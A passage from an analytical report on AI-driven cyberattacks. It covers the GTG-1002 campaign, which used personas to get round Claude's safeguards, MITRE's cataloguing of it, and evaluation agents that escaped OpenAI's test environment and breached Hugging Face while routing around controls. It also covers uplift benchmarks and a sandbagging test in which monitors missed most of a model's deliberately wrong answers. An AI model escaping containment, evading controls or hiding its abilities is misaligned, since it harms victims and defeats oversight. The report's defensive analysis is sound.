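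Autonomy could also affect the score less directly. Claude grades technical skill from an attacker's prompts and use of tools. One criterion is whether the tools are custom-built, so a custom scaffold would presumably raise the grade. The impact part of the score covers the consequences of AI's involvement, which will tend to be larger when an agent does more of the work.

The finding about lateral movement has a similar problem. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, which made it the best marker of a high-risk account. But Guru and colleagues write that activities such as lateral movement "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If those weights feed into each account's total, they produce part of the gap. The quoted phrase may instead mean only that accounts with these activities tended to score highly,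 in which case the scoring method did not create the gap.

They tested whether their results depended on the skill grade. Without it, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). They don't report the same test for the interface marks, though that test would have been more relevant to their argument about autonomy.

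The weak correlation between breadth and risk does not depend on counting autonomy twice. The explanation for GTG-1002's score has weaker support, because it comes from the investigators' reading of a single campaign. A state-sponsored group with clear intent that broke into government systems would earn many of the 65 points for threat and impact even if people had done much more of the work. To show that orchestration makes the difference, Anthropic would need to compare accounts with similar intent and targets, some with such a scaffold and some without, which its study doesn't do.

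The sample also has limits. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned, because it had enough detail about their activities. Attackers who used other companies' models, revealed little in their prompts or avoided detection could look quite different.

### Two lists for one campaign

MITRE had catalogued GTG-1002's campaign before Anthropic's study came out. *Campaigns*, a changelog from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign" among the additions in version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026.

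MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, and Anthropic lists 30. None of the 26 is specific to lateral movement, though MITRE's written summary mentions it. Anthropic's list includes remote login and the exploitation of remote services, both of which ATT&CK classifies as lateral movement. MITRE instead recorded the use of stolen credentials as Valid Accounts, a technique that ATT&CK places under other tactics.

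Some of the difference may arise because MITRE cites Anthropic's public reports of November 2025, while Anthropic had the underlying records. The two also used different versions of the catalogue. Still, a reader relying on MITRE's list alone would miss the tactic that Anthropic considers the strongest marker of high risk. If two informed organisations can disagree about that tactic in the same campaign, small differences between attackers' technique profiles don't mean much.

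MITRE's entry mentions autonomy only in its prose. The summary says that agents carried out operations with "minimal human involvement", and the note on Automated Collection adds that Claude Code gathered data without human direction. The techniques are listed alphabetically, with nothing to show the order in which they were used or who decided on each step. Software that compares lists of techniques will therefore show that the group obtained an AI tool and automated some of its collection, but not that agents did most of the work.

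### What MITRE added in versions 19 and 20

Both releases of 2026 added entries related to AI.

| Version | Addition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (April) | Query Public AI Services | Using AI services to research targets and plan operations |
| 19 | Generate Content | Producing text, audio, images or video for an attack |
| 19 | Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign | GTG-1002's operation |
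| 19 | LAMEHUG | Malware that consults a language model while it runs |
| 20 (October) | Direct and Indirect Prompt Injection | Giving an AI system malicious instructions, either openly or hidden in material it reads |
| 20 | Anti-Automation Evasion | Judging by its name, getting past controls that block automated activity |
| 20 | Campaign against Mexican government bodies | A breach that MITRE calls "AI-assisted" |

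None of the techniques in the table is about orchestration. The version 19 techniques come from *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks the three version 20 techniques as new.

MITRE's definition of *Generate Content* doesn't require AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that attackers may produce content themselves, buy it or use AI-assisted tools. A fake email therefore gets the same label whether the attacker wrote it by hand or asked a model to write it. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* is more specific to AI, and covers asking a model to collect and analyse public information about a target, such as its staff and technology. But it describes a person asking for help, or at most an agent doing research, and doesn't cover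 running the attack.

LAMEHUG is a closer example of adaptation during an attack. Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026), a commentary on the April release, describes it as malware that queries a language model during live operations to adapt its behaviour, and links it to the Russian group Fancy Bear. But MITRE lists it as software, and an entry for one program does not give analysts a general term for this kind of adaptation.

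The unknown attacker in the Mexican campaign also used AI for much of the work. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in February 2026. These showed that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of intrusions into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was a municipal water utility, where the attacker used AI to identify and target industrial control systems.

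MITRE calls one of these campaigns "AI-orchestrated" and the other "AI-assisted", so its analysts evidently see a difference in how much the AI did. They can express that difference in a title or a description, but they have no field for recording it so that campaigns can be compared.

### ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems

MITRE maintains a separate catalogue called ATLAS, in which AI is the target. Cunningham (2026), a programme manager at MITRE, writes of preparing defenders for attacks "targeting AI". Many ATLAS tactics share names with those in ATT&CK but have narrower meanings. Persistence in ATT&CK means keeping access to a compromised system, while MITRE describes it in ATLAS as keeping a foothold through AI software or artefacts, such as poisoned training data or a manipulated model.

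GTG-1002's campaign belongs partly in each catalogue. The group attacked an AI system when it used false personas to get around Claude's safeguards, which is a matter for ATLAS. Claude then broke into companies' ordinary computer networks, which falls under ATT&CK even though the attacker used AI. ATT&CK's new prompt injection techniques make the boundary less clear because they also cover attacks on AI systems. Treating AI as a target, as ATLAS and these new techniques do, does not help to describe an AI system that is the attacker.

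### Should orchestration have its own category?

Anthropic proposes adding "cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for autonomous and decision-making behaviour that links several techniques. Its examples include an agent orchestrating an entire kill chain and choosing targets by itself. In June, the company said it was discussing changes with MITRE. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released four months later, did not increase the number of Enterprise tactics. In the release notes, MITRE announced new AI-related techniques but no cross-cutting category.

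According to Positive Technologies, MITRE reasons that its catalogue describes behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. Other research partly supports this. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of work released around the Black Hat security conference in August, concludes that AI is adding speed and scale without replacing familiar attack methods. Anthropic's data also support this, subject to the caveat about its method, because every observation fit the existing catalogue.

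MITRE's position is also consistent with how ATT&CK treats human attackers. The catalogue records the actions that follow from their decisions, but has no technique for the decisions themselves, such as an intruder abandoning one machine to try another or a team leader assigning targets. On this view, an agent that makes the same decisions doesn't need a new entry either.

But leaving decisions out of the catalogue mattered very little when people made nearly all of them. Attackers now range from GTG-1002, which relied on human approvals, to the agents at Hugging Face, which organised themselves. How decisions are made affects how quickly an attacker can change course and whether a human might stop the attack. Two attackers could make decisions differently but use identical techniques, and they would look the same in ATT&CK, so Anthropic is right that the catalogue omits something useful.

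The disagreement probably comes partly from what each organisation can see. Anthropic can read the prompts and follow the agent's choices on its own platform, whereas a victim mostly sees the commands that reach its network. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) concedes that much of this querying happens outside the target's view and advises defenders to look for related stages, such as initial access. Orchestration is also hard for the target to see, but MITRE included Query Public AI Services despite that problem, so poor visibility alone is not a reason to leave orchestration out.

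Orchestration is hard to place in ATT&CK because it is neither a tactic nor a technique. It concerns how an attacker gets from one action to the next. A label for the whole campaign would be easy to add, but it would hide differences such as GTG-1002's mix of autonomous work and human approval. To show those differences, analysts would have to attach information about orchestration to the links between actions. MITRE's Attack Flow diagrams already represent these links, but ATT&CK's lists do not.

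Investigators would also need to know who or what made each decision. In the Hugging Face case, they needed OpenAI's internal records just to count the agents. Companies that host models could often provide this information about their own users. But if an attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, no hosting company has the records, and investigators may have to infer how autonomous the attack was from its speed and pattern.

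## Do stages still help defenders against a fast-moving agent?

Defenders can stop an intrusion without knowing who or what chose each step, as long as they recognise the steps and block enough of them in time. Staged models still help defenders recognise the steps, because agents leave many of the same traces as human intruders. The models are a less reliable guide to blocking those steps, because an agent that fails in one place can quickly try another.

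### Steps an agent cannot skip

Because the steps depended on one another, the Hugging Face intrusion followed a familiar pattern, at least once the agents were inside. The company describes "a standard escalation shape" in a passage that Schneier quotes. After running code on a production server, the agents looked around, installed more tools, opened a command channel and then moved into the clusters and the internal network.

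A defender who finds one of these steps can still work backwards, as Hutchins and colleagues recommended in 2011, because something must have come before it. But the defender has to search more widely when hundreds of agents share stolen credentials, because the break-in that gave one agent access may appear only in another agent's record.

The weaknesses were also ordinary. In timeline extracts collected by skybrian, Hugging Face lists unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials among them, and thinks a capable person could have exploited the same flaws. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent*, a security vendor's commentary, treats the incident as early evidence that standard security practices work against machines too. But the agents got in and stayed for days, which is stronger evidence that gaps in those practices do harm than that closing them would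 have been enough.

### Elastic's mapping

Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules in products it sells, so it has an interest in finding matches. It identifies four outcomes that recur in this intrusion and similar ones, and advises customers to keep alerts for those outcomes on even when an approved AI tool triggers them.

| Outcome | What the rules look for | Where the evidence appears |
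|---|---|---|
| Code runs on a server that handles outside data | A data-processing program starts a command shell or a download tool | The server |
| Someone collects credentials | A program searches for secrets or opens cloud credential files | The server |
| Someone uses those credentials | Unusual logins, permission checks or bulk reading of secrets | Audit logs of the cluster and the cloud account |
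| A program contacts an unusual destination | A connection to an unfamiliar address, often after the program has encoded data | Network records |

Elastic prefers these rules to ones that look for a sequence of events, which it considers easier to evade. An agent can produce the four outcomes in any order, or repeat one fifty times, and each still leaves a trace. The mapping therefore supports naming and separation, two of the claims people can make for a staged model, but barely relies on order.

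Elastic's mapping does not show that its rules would have caught the agents in time. Elastic wrote it after Hugging Face published what happened, and used mock data to demonstrate how its software groups alerts into an attack. Elastic gives no false-alarm rate. It also disclaims complete coverage of the variants the agents tried and of agent software designed to evade its rules.

A rule that detects unexpected command shells would have missed the agents when they first stole credentials from Hugging Face, because they made a server disclose files without running any code there. A rule in the third row might have caught them when they used the stolen credentials.

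Hugging Face's responders also noticed signs that the intruder was an agent. It repeated actions seconds after they had succeeded, and it followed skilled moves with malformed commands. Elastic recommends using such signs as context when sorting alerts, but not as the sole grounds for blocking. The signs concern how the attacker chooses its actions, so they don't fit naturally into a staged model, which classifies actions by what they achieve.

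### What happened when defenders blocked a route

Hugging Face's data-processing system accepted remote data only from approved web addresses. According to Elastic, this check blocked the agents' early attempts to reach an internal cloud service that holds credentials. The agents then switched to reading local files, which the check did not cover. When another control stopped direct outbound traffic, they relayed their traffic through a public application on Hugging Face's platform, as noze reports.

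Something similar had already happened at OpenAI, where agents took over an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environment. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths the agents had used and restricted the requests they could make. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another flaw in the same service and reached the internet.

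In each of these cases a defender broke a link and the attack continued. The Hugging Face agents kept testing new paths and returning to old leads, though most of their actions made no progress. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that coordination let them pursue goals they could not have achieved alone. A defender who shuts out one agent after it has shared a discovery still has to deal with the others.

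The 2011 method depended on intruders reusing tools and infrastructure, and the agents made part of it harder to apply. They spread their command channel over more than a hundred single-use addresses on ordinary public services. Blocking one address would have achieved little, and a filter based on website reputation would have let the traffic through.

But the attackers disguised their data with the same key throughout the campaign. Once Hugging Face's investigators had replicated it, they recovered four times as many of the stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. This helped them establish the damage after the attack, but not stop it.

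### When does breaking one link stop the attack?

Breaking a link is certain to stop an attack only if every route to the target passes through it. Suppose an agent has 50 independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success. It has about a 92% chance of succeeding on at least one, and still about 92% if defenders close one route.

If all 50 routes pass through one shared point, defenders can cut the agent's chance of success to zero by closing it. A control there that stops 90% of attempts cuts each route's chance to 0.5% and the total to about 22%. That is a large improvement, but an agent that can try each route ten times brings the total back to 92%.

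Whether retrying helps an agent depends on why its attempts fail. A filter that misses some malicious requests may let the hundredth variation through. If an account lacks permission to read a file, repeated requests will keep failing unless the agent finds a flaw in the permission system or gets into an account that has permission. Limits on access should therefore work better than filters against an attacker that can easily retry many times.

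Retries also carry a risk of detection. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and each failure has a 2% chance of raising an alert that ends the attack immediately. The agent then succeeds only about 20% of the time, even with unlimited attempts and no matter how fast it works.

If responders need an hour to act on the alert, however, the agent gets over 300 more attempts and has about an 80% chance of succeeding in that time. This assumes one attempt every 11 seconds, the average pace of the recorded actions on 11 July. An intruder who makes one attempt every ten minutes gets six attempts and has a 3% chance. This example is hypothetical, and most real actions are not fresh attempts on the target. But it shows that an agent's speed matters mainly because of the delay between an alert and the response.

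Defenders can block a single route to a target or a point that several routes share. At Hugging Face, the check on web addresses blocked one route to the cloud credential service, but the agents reached it from inside the cluster once they could run code there. After the incident, Hugging Face blocked access to the service from workloads across the whole cluster, which covers both routes.

Many routes also depended on credentials. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, the agents used a single stolen credential to get administrator rights over several clusters, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account far too much access. Correcting that mistake would have removed their fastest way to spread, but it might not have stopped them, since they already fully controlled at least one machine. They also obtained a key that let them issue valid credentials, so cancelling the stolen ones would not have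 been enough.

A component that every agent shares can also be a weakness. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design of OpenAI's test environment, which let every agent reach a single component with network access. The company defended that component in early July, but the agents needed only one way through that OpenAI had not closed. Horatau recommends assuming that containment will eventually fail and putting further defences behind it.

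OpenAI similarly concludes that its controls must be independent. Two controls that each stop 90% of attempts together stop 99%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. The second adds almost no protection if an attacker can switch off both with the same stolen administrator account.

### Proposals to replace the chain

In *From Kill Chain to Kill Cycle*, Portnoy argues that AI turns the kill chain into a loop inside the victim's network. A model running on the victim's own machines would need no outside instructions and could write its code on the spot. Defenders who watch for incoming malware and outgoing command-and-control traffic would have nothing to intercept. Portnoy works at Mindgard, a security company that is building AI software of the kind he describes.

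His evidence that agents can adapt inside a network comes mainly from experience. The automated attack tools he used to work on gained a foothold and then waited weeks for an analyst, because no script could decide what to do about an unfamiliar device. Language models can, and the Hugging Face intrusion supports him on this point.

He also cites two measures of speed. CrowdStrike found that the time intruders take to move beyond the first machine fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025. Mandiant's median time for one criminal group to hand access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* attributes the second fall to access sellers, who now install the buyer's malware in advance. This improves logistics without requiring an attacker that can reason. Portnoy does not give separate figures for AI agents.

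In the best-documented cases, the agent's loop crossed the victim's boundary. OpenAI's models ran on OpenAI's systems, and GTG-1002 used a model that Anthropic hosted, so commands had to travel between the agents and their victims. This traffic was hard to recognise at Hugging Face. A loop that stays inside the boundary, as Portnoy describes, may become common once attackers can run capable models unnoticed on other people's machines.

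Portnoy's advice on deception is more useful now. An agent acts on what it reads, so defenders can feed it fake credentials, false signs of success and misleading text. If the attacker makes the agent ignore such feedback, the agent also loses the ability to adapt. Portnoy reports that his own attack agent wasted a lot of computing power on a target that another AI product had made up.

SANS, which trains security professionals, also recommends decoys after the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents' reconnaissance had produced signals that were each too weak to be escalated, whereas an attempt to use a fake credential is a strong signal. Neither Portnoy nor SANS offers a controlled test of how often agents fall for decoys. Defenders can use decoys without abandoning the kill chain, because "deceive" was already one of the six responses in Lockheed Martin's grid.

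Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, propose a different kind of loop, in which the attacker's and defender's chains become intertwined. Both sides use agents that observe, reason and act continuously, so each side's moves change what the other does next. In their example of malware detection, defenders train a detector, attackers alter their malware until it evades the detector, and defenders retrain it.

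Li and Zhu treat this as a repeated game. They conclude that defenders should aim to limit damage, keep essential functions running and recover quickly, because they cannot prevent every attack. This argument is based on game theory, not on records of intrusions by agents. Li and Zhu still use stages, comparing the uses of AI in attack and defence at each stage of the kill chain.

OpenAI's attempt to close off its package service in early July is a small example of such a loop, with one defensive move and one reply. But Hugging Face's defenders did not interfere with the agents for most of the intrusion, so the agents were mainly adapting to fixed controls. A coupled model would describe that contest well only if defenders could respond during it.

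Researchers have not generally given up on stages. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) still organises its survey of agents in cybersecurity around a lifecycle of attack and defence. It also describes a cycle, but that cycle connects the security of agents themselves with the use of agents in security work.

### How Hugging Face detected the agents

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face says that it detected the intrusion with the help of software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. No single alert revealed it, and the company says that correlating several signals did. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, several layers of security had produced signals. The alerts did not get the priority they deserved, and nobody put them together while the attack was running.

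knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, offers an explanation that fits both accounts. Hugging Face's tools did connect some of the signals, but the warning failed to reach the engineer on call. The company's own repairs point the same way. The agents had spread through its clusters over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

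The agents' last recorded action came about 39 and a half hours after they used the over-privileged credential. A person who had acted on an early alert might well have had time to limit the damage, even though the agents were fast.

OpenAI had an even earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network for open services. This is ordinary reconnaissance, the earliest stage of the kill chain. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation, but people misjudged what it meant, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

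The number of actions makes such judgements harder. Every failed attempt leaves evidence, but Hugging Face found that thousands of failures also hid the path that worked. The company estimates that its AI analysis agents did in hours what would normally take days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need one.

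October guidance from Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant addresses the same problem of "machine-speed intrusions". Hugging Face's priorities are strict isolation of evaluations, narrow trust boundaries, short-lived credentials, blocked access to the cloud credential service, and detection that quickly connects activity across systems. The first four limit what an attacker can reach, whatever order it works in, and only detection depends on someone recognising the attack while it is happening.

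## How are evaluations of cyber uplift structured?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking ability at the time. AI developers run such tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm and how strong its safeguards need to be. In cybersecurity, they want to measure uplift, or how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Most of the tests measure how well the model does a hacking task by itself, and developers have to infer uplift from the results because few tests measure it directly.

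### Skill, speed and autonomy

A model gives attackers uplift in skill if it lets them do something they couldn't do before, such as write a working exploit. It gives uplift in speed and scale if they could already do the work but can now do it faster or against more targets. It gives uplift through autonomy if it runs the attack itself, so the attacker's ability and working hours matter much less.

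One attack can involve more than one kind of uplift. The state-sponsored hackers of GTG-1002, for instance, were presumably skilled already, but the model's autonomy let them work at a larger scale. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person spent at most ten minutes on a weakness that took the model up to four hours to find and exploit. At that rate, one person could supervise 48 such jobs in an eight-hour day.

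OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offence risk broadly enough to cover all of this. The definition includes lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and a greater potential impact from their attacks. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that most companies' thresholds focus on substantial help for people with little expertise and on attacks that a model carries out from start to finish. The thresholds rarely address help for elite groups, which could do the most damage with a model even though they may need it least. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a small gain for thousands of novices with a large gain for one attacker.

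### Measuring help to a person

Uplift is the difference a model makes to people's success rate, so measuring it requires comparing how they do with and without the model. Suppose 10% of novices complete a hacking task with a search engine and 40% complete it with a model, while experts go from 80% to 85%. The uplift is 30 percentage points for novices and 5 for experts. If the model succeeds 60% of the time when working alone, neither figure can be calculated from that score. The score also doesn't explain why novices using the model did worse than the model alone. They may have interrupted it or asked for the wrong things.

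Researchers can measure the difference a model makes with a controlled trial, often called an uplift study. They randomly assign people to work with the model or with other resources, give everyone the same task, and compare how many finish or how long they take. The main advantage of this design is the comparison group, which shows what people could have done without the model.

These trials need many participants. If 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, the success rate is four times as high with the model, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if the model made no difference. Volunteers also can't spend weeks on one attack, and they have different motives from criminals.

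Trials with human participants become less informative as models need less help. If an agent can do the whole task after one instruction, novices and experts will both succeed about as often as the agent does alone, so testing only the agent would give about the same result. But if people still choose targets or correct the model's mistakes, as GTG-1002's operators did, testing the model alone will miss part of what the attacker gains.

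OpenAI relied on tests of the model itself to assess the cyber ability of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to earlier uplift studies in its biology section, but describes the cyber evidence as a combination of automated benchmarks and expert-driven assessments.

### Questions, puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest tests give a model multiple-choice or open-ended questions about security and check whether its answers are correct. These tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but they don't require the model to apply security knowledge in practice, and the questions may have been in its training data.

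In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), an agent gets hacking tools and a self-contained puzzle, such as a vulnerable program, and succeeds by retrieving a hidden string. The designers decide what to attack and when the job is done, both of which a real attacker would have to work out. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers use different scaffolds, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that models may have been trained on public solutions. It also notes that evaluators can use CTFs to measure an agent at different parts of the kill chain. This use assumes that the stages are separable.

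Capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) have quickly become outdated. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI has since retired its internal CTFs because models had become too good for the scores to distinguish between them.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can try an attack from start to finish. The agent gets network access and an objective, and has to work out its own route through several machines. This tests combinations of skills that a single puzzle can't. Ranges often have no defenders, though, so an agent may be able to make conspicuous mistakes that would get it caught on a defended network.

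### Benchmarks for finding and exploiting flaws

OpenAI replaced its older tests with benchmarks that focus on software flaws. The table describes five of them. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports the scores for the first four, and OpenAI reports the score for the fifth.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to work with | What counts as success | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, with source code and the patch for each | Up to 16 graded steps towards running its own code | 100% | 78.5% |
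| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Running code on the target through the intended flaw | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Two JavaScript engines with 183 confirmed flaws | An input that triggers the intended flaw | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs without their source code | Meeting all six objectives for a program, on the first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
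| Sandbox Bench | Source code for 22 targets, nearly all with flaws unknown to their makers | Recovering a protected string | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The scoring rules explain some of the differences between these results. ExploitBench gives an agent five attempts at each flaw, and full credit if it runs its own code in any of them. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get full credit for about 97% of the flaws (1 − 0.5⁵). ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress.

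ExploitGym also uses an AI judge to reject solutions that rely on an unrelated flaw or a shortcut. This makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit the flaw it was given, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The agents at Hugging Face made progress partly by abandoning blocked routes and trying others, and a benchmark that accepts only the intended route can count that kind of adaptation as a failure.

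The five benchmarks mainly test the weaponization and exploitation stages of the kill chain, and none covers a whole intrusion. Each gives the agent a target and material to work with, and the agent doesn't have to move through a victim's network, steal anything or avoid being noticed.

### Expert-led assessment

Security experts can also test a model on real software, where nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw. In many of these tests the expert guides the model, which makes it hard to tell whose skill produced the result. For Astra, OpenAI had its experts supervise for safety and check the results, but prohibited them from contributing ideas or influencing the direction of the research.

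Astra received a goal, source code, working copies of the software and standard research tools. It had web access and could run up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). To succeed, it had to find previously unknown flaws and use them to compromise the target.

This is a much harder test than ExploitBench, and memorised solutions are less of a concern because the flaws are new. But the trials take many hours each, so there are few of them. The experts still chose the targets, and the model could attack copies in a laboratory without having to avoid detection.

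### From threat model to safeguards

Developers decide what to test by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would target and how. The Frontier Model Forum recommends laying out "clear kill chains" and suggests Lockheed Martin's model and ATT&CK as starting points. Developers then look for the bottleneck in the attack and check whether the AI model removes it, so the bottleneck claim is central to evaluation.

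Suppose an attack takes ten days, eight of them spent developing an exploit. An AI model that does this work ten times faster reduces the total to 2.8 days. If exploit development takes only two of the ten days, the same model reduces the total to 8.2 days. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases, so the estimate of uplift depends heavily on whether the threat model has the right bottleneck.

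The Forum lists five abilities that may indicate a model has reached a dangerous level:

- planning an attack
- discovering a zero-day
- developing complex malware
- gaining further privileges, for instance by moving laterally
- attacking a hardened (well-protected) target autonomously

The first four are parts of an attack, and the last is a complete operation. The Forum recommends comparing the model's performance with what other available resources can do. It also says that no single result is likely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that the field has not worked out which combination of results would.

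A capability threshold is the level at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because a better scaffold or more time might have revealed an ability the evaluators missed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

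A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI told two models to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety. A high score is more reliable, since a model can't fake a working exploit.

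### Thresholds at three companies

A model can meet each of OpenAI's thresholds in two ways, one defined by skills and the other by whole operations. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a mixture of both.

| Threshold | Wording about skill | Wording about whole operations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets |
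| OpenAI, Critical | Finding zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use, and building working exploits for them, "without human intervention" | Devising and carrying out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or developing complex malware | Orchestrating extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect |

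Anthropic listed its entries as examples of a broader ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". That ability includes helping a person as well as acting autonomously.

Anthropic has since reorganised its policies. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four capability thresholds, none of which is about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one concerns automated research. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet a California law. That framework sorts models' abilities into tiers.

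Anthropic can still act on cyber risk outside its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary, describes the decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly as a separate judgement about cyber capabilities. Acting outside the policy gives the company flexibility but makes it harder for outsiders to predict which test result would lead it to withhold a model.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm. In the Forum's table, its "Cyber uplift level 1" applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes thresholds of this type as covering both uplift and autonomous action. This definition addresses the outcome people care about and doesn't assume that attacks follow particular stages. But no benchmark measures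 expected harm, so the company has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, what they could have done without it and how much damage would follow.

OpenAI's wording is easier to test but could miss some kinds of uplift. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, argues that the High threshold requires automation, but a model might help human attackers enormously before it could automate their work. The objection seems right about the quoted examples, but OpenAI could answer that the threshold covers any model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and that automation is only one way to do that.

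The thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI took these measures without waiting for a firm finding, which makes sense if low scores can't establish that a model is safe.

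The firm finding came on 1 September, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions in the table above Astra satisfied. Either one is enough, so a model could qualify through zero-day exploits without showing that it can carry out a complete attack, or through a complete attack without showing that it can produce zero-day exploits.

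The company first cited Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. That result doesn't directly support either condition, because the flaws were already public, the agent had the patches, and the target was a JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser.

OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training (contamination). In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, previously known flaw and used it to run its own code. An attacker could do the same against unpatched software, so this was a real ability, but it wasn't the ability to develop an exploit from unfamiliar information.

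The company built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

Astra's fall from 100% to 39% is weaker evidence of contamination than it appears, because the two figures probably measure different things. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution, whereas the original score takes the best of five attempts and gives partial credit. The newer figure can't be a count of the flaws that Astra exploited, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. It is probably an average over repeated attempts, which would be lower than a best-of-five score for the same performance. The new flaws may also be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell even more steeply, from 78.5% to 11.5%, so these factors may have affected its results at least as much as Astra's.

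While working on the new set, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. This is more relevant to the first condition than the score, because nobody had told the model about those flaws. Sandbox Bench provides similar evidence. Astra beat 10 of the 22 targets, and at least nine of those successes involved a zero-day, since all but one of the flaws in that benchmark were zero-days.

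The expert-led assessment provides the most direct evidence. Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

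Taken together, this evidence supports the first condition fairly well, although several of its terms leave room for argument:

- **"Many" systems.** The expert-led trials covered one browser and one operating system, and the case for "many" has to come from the other tests.
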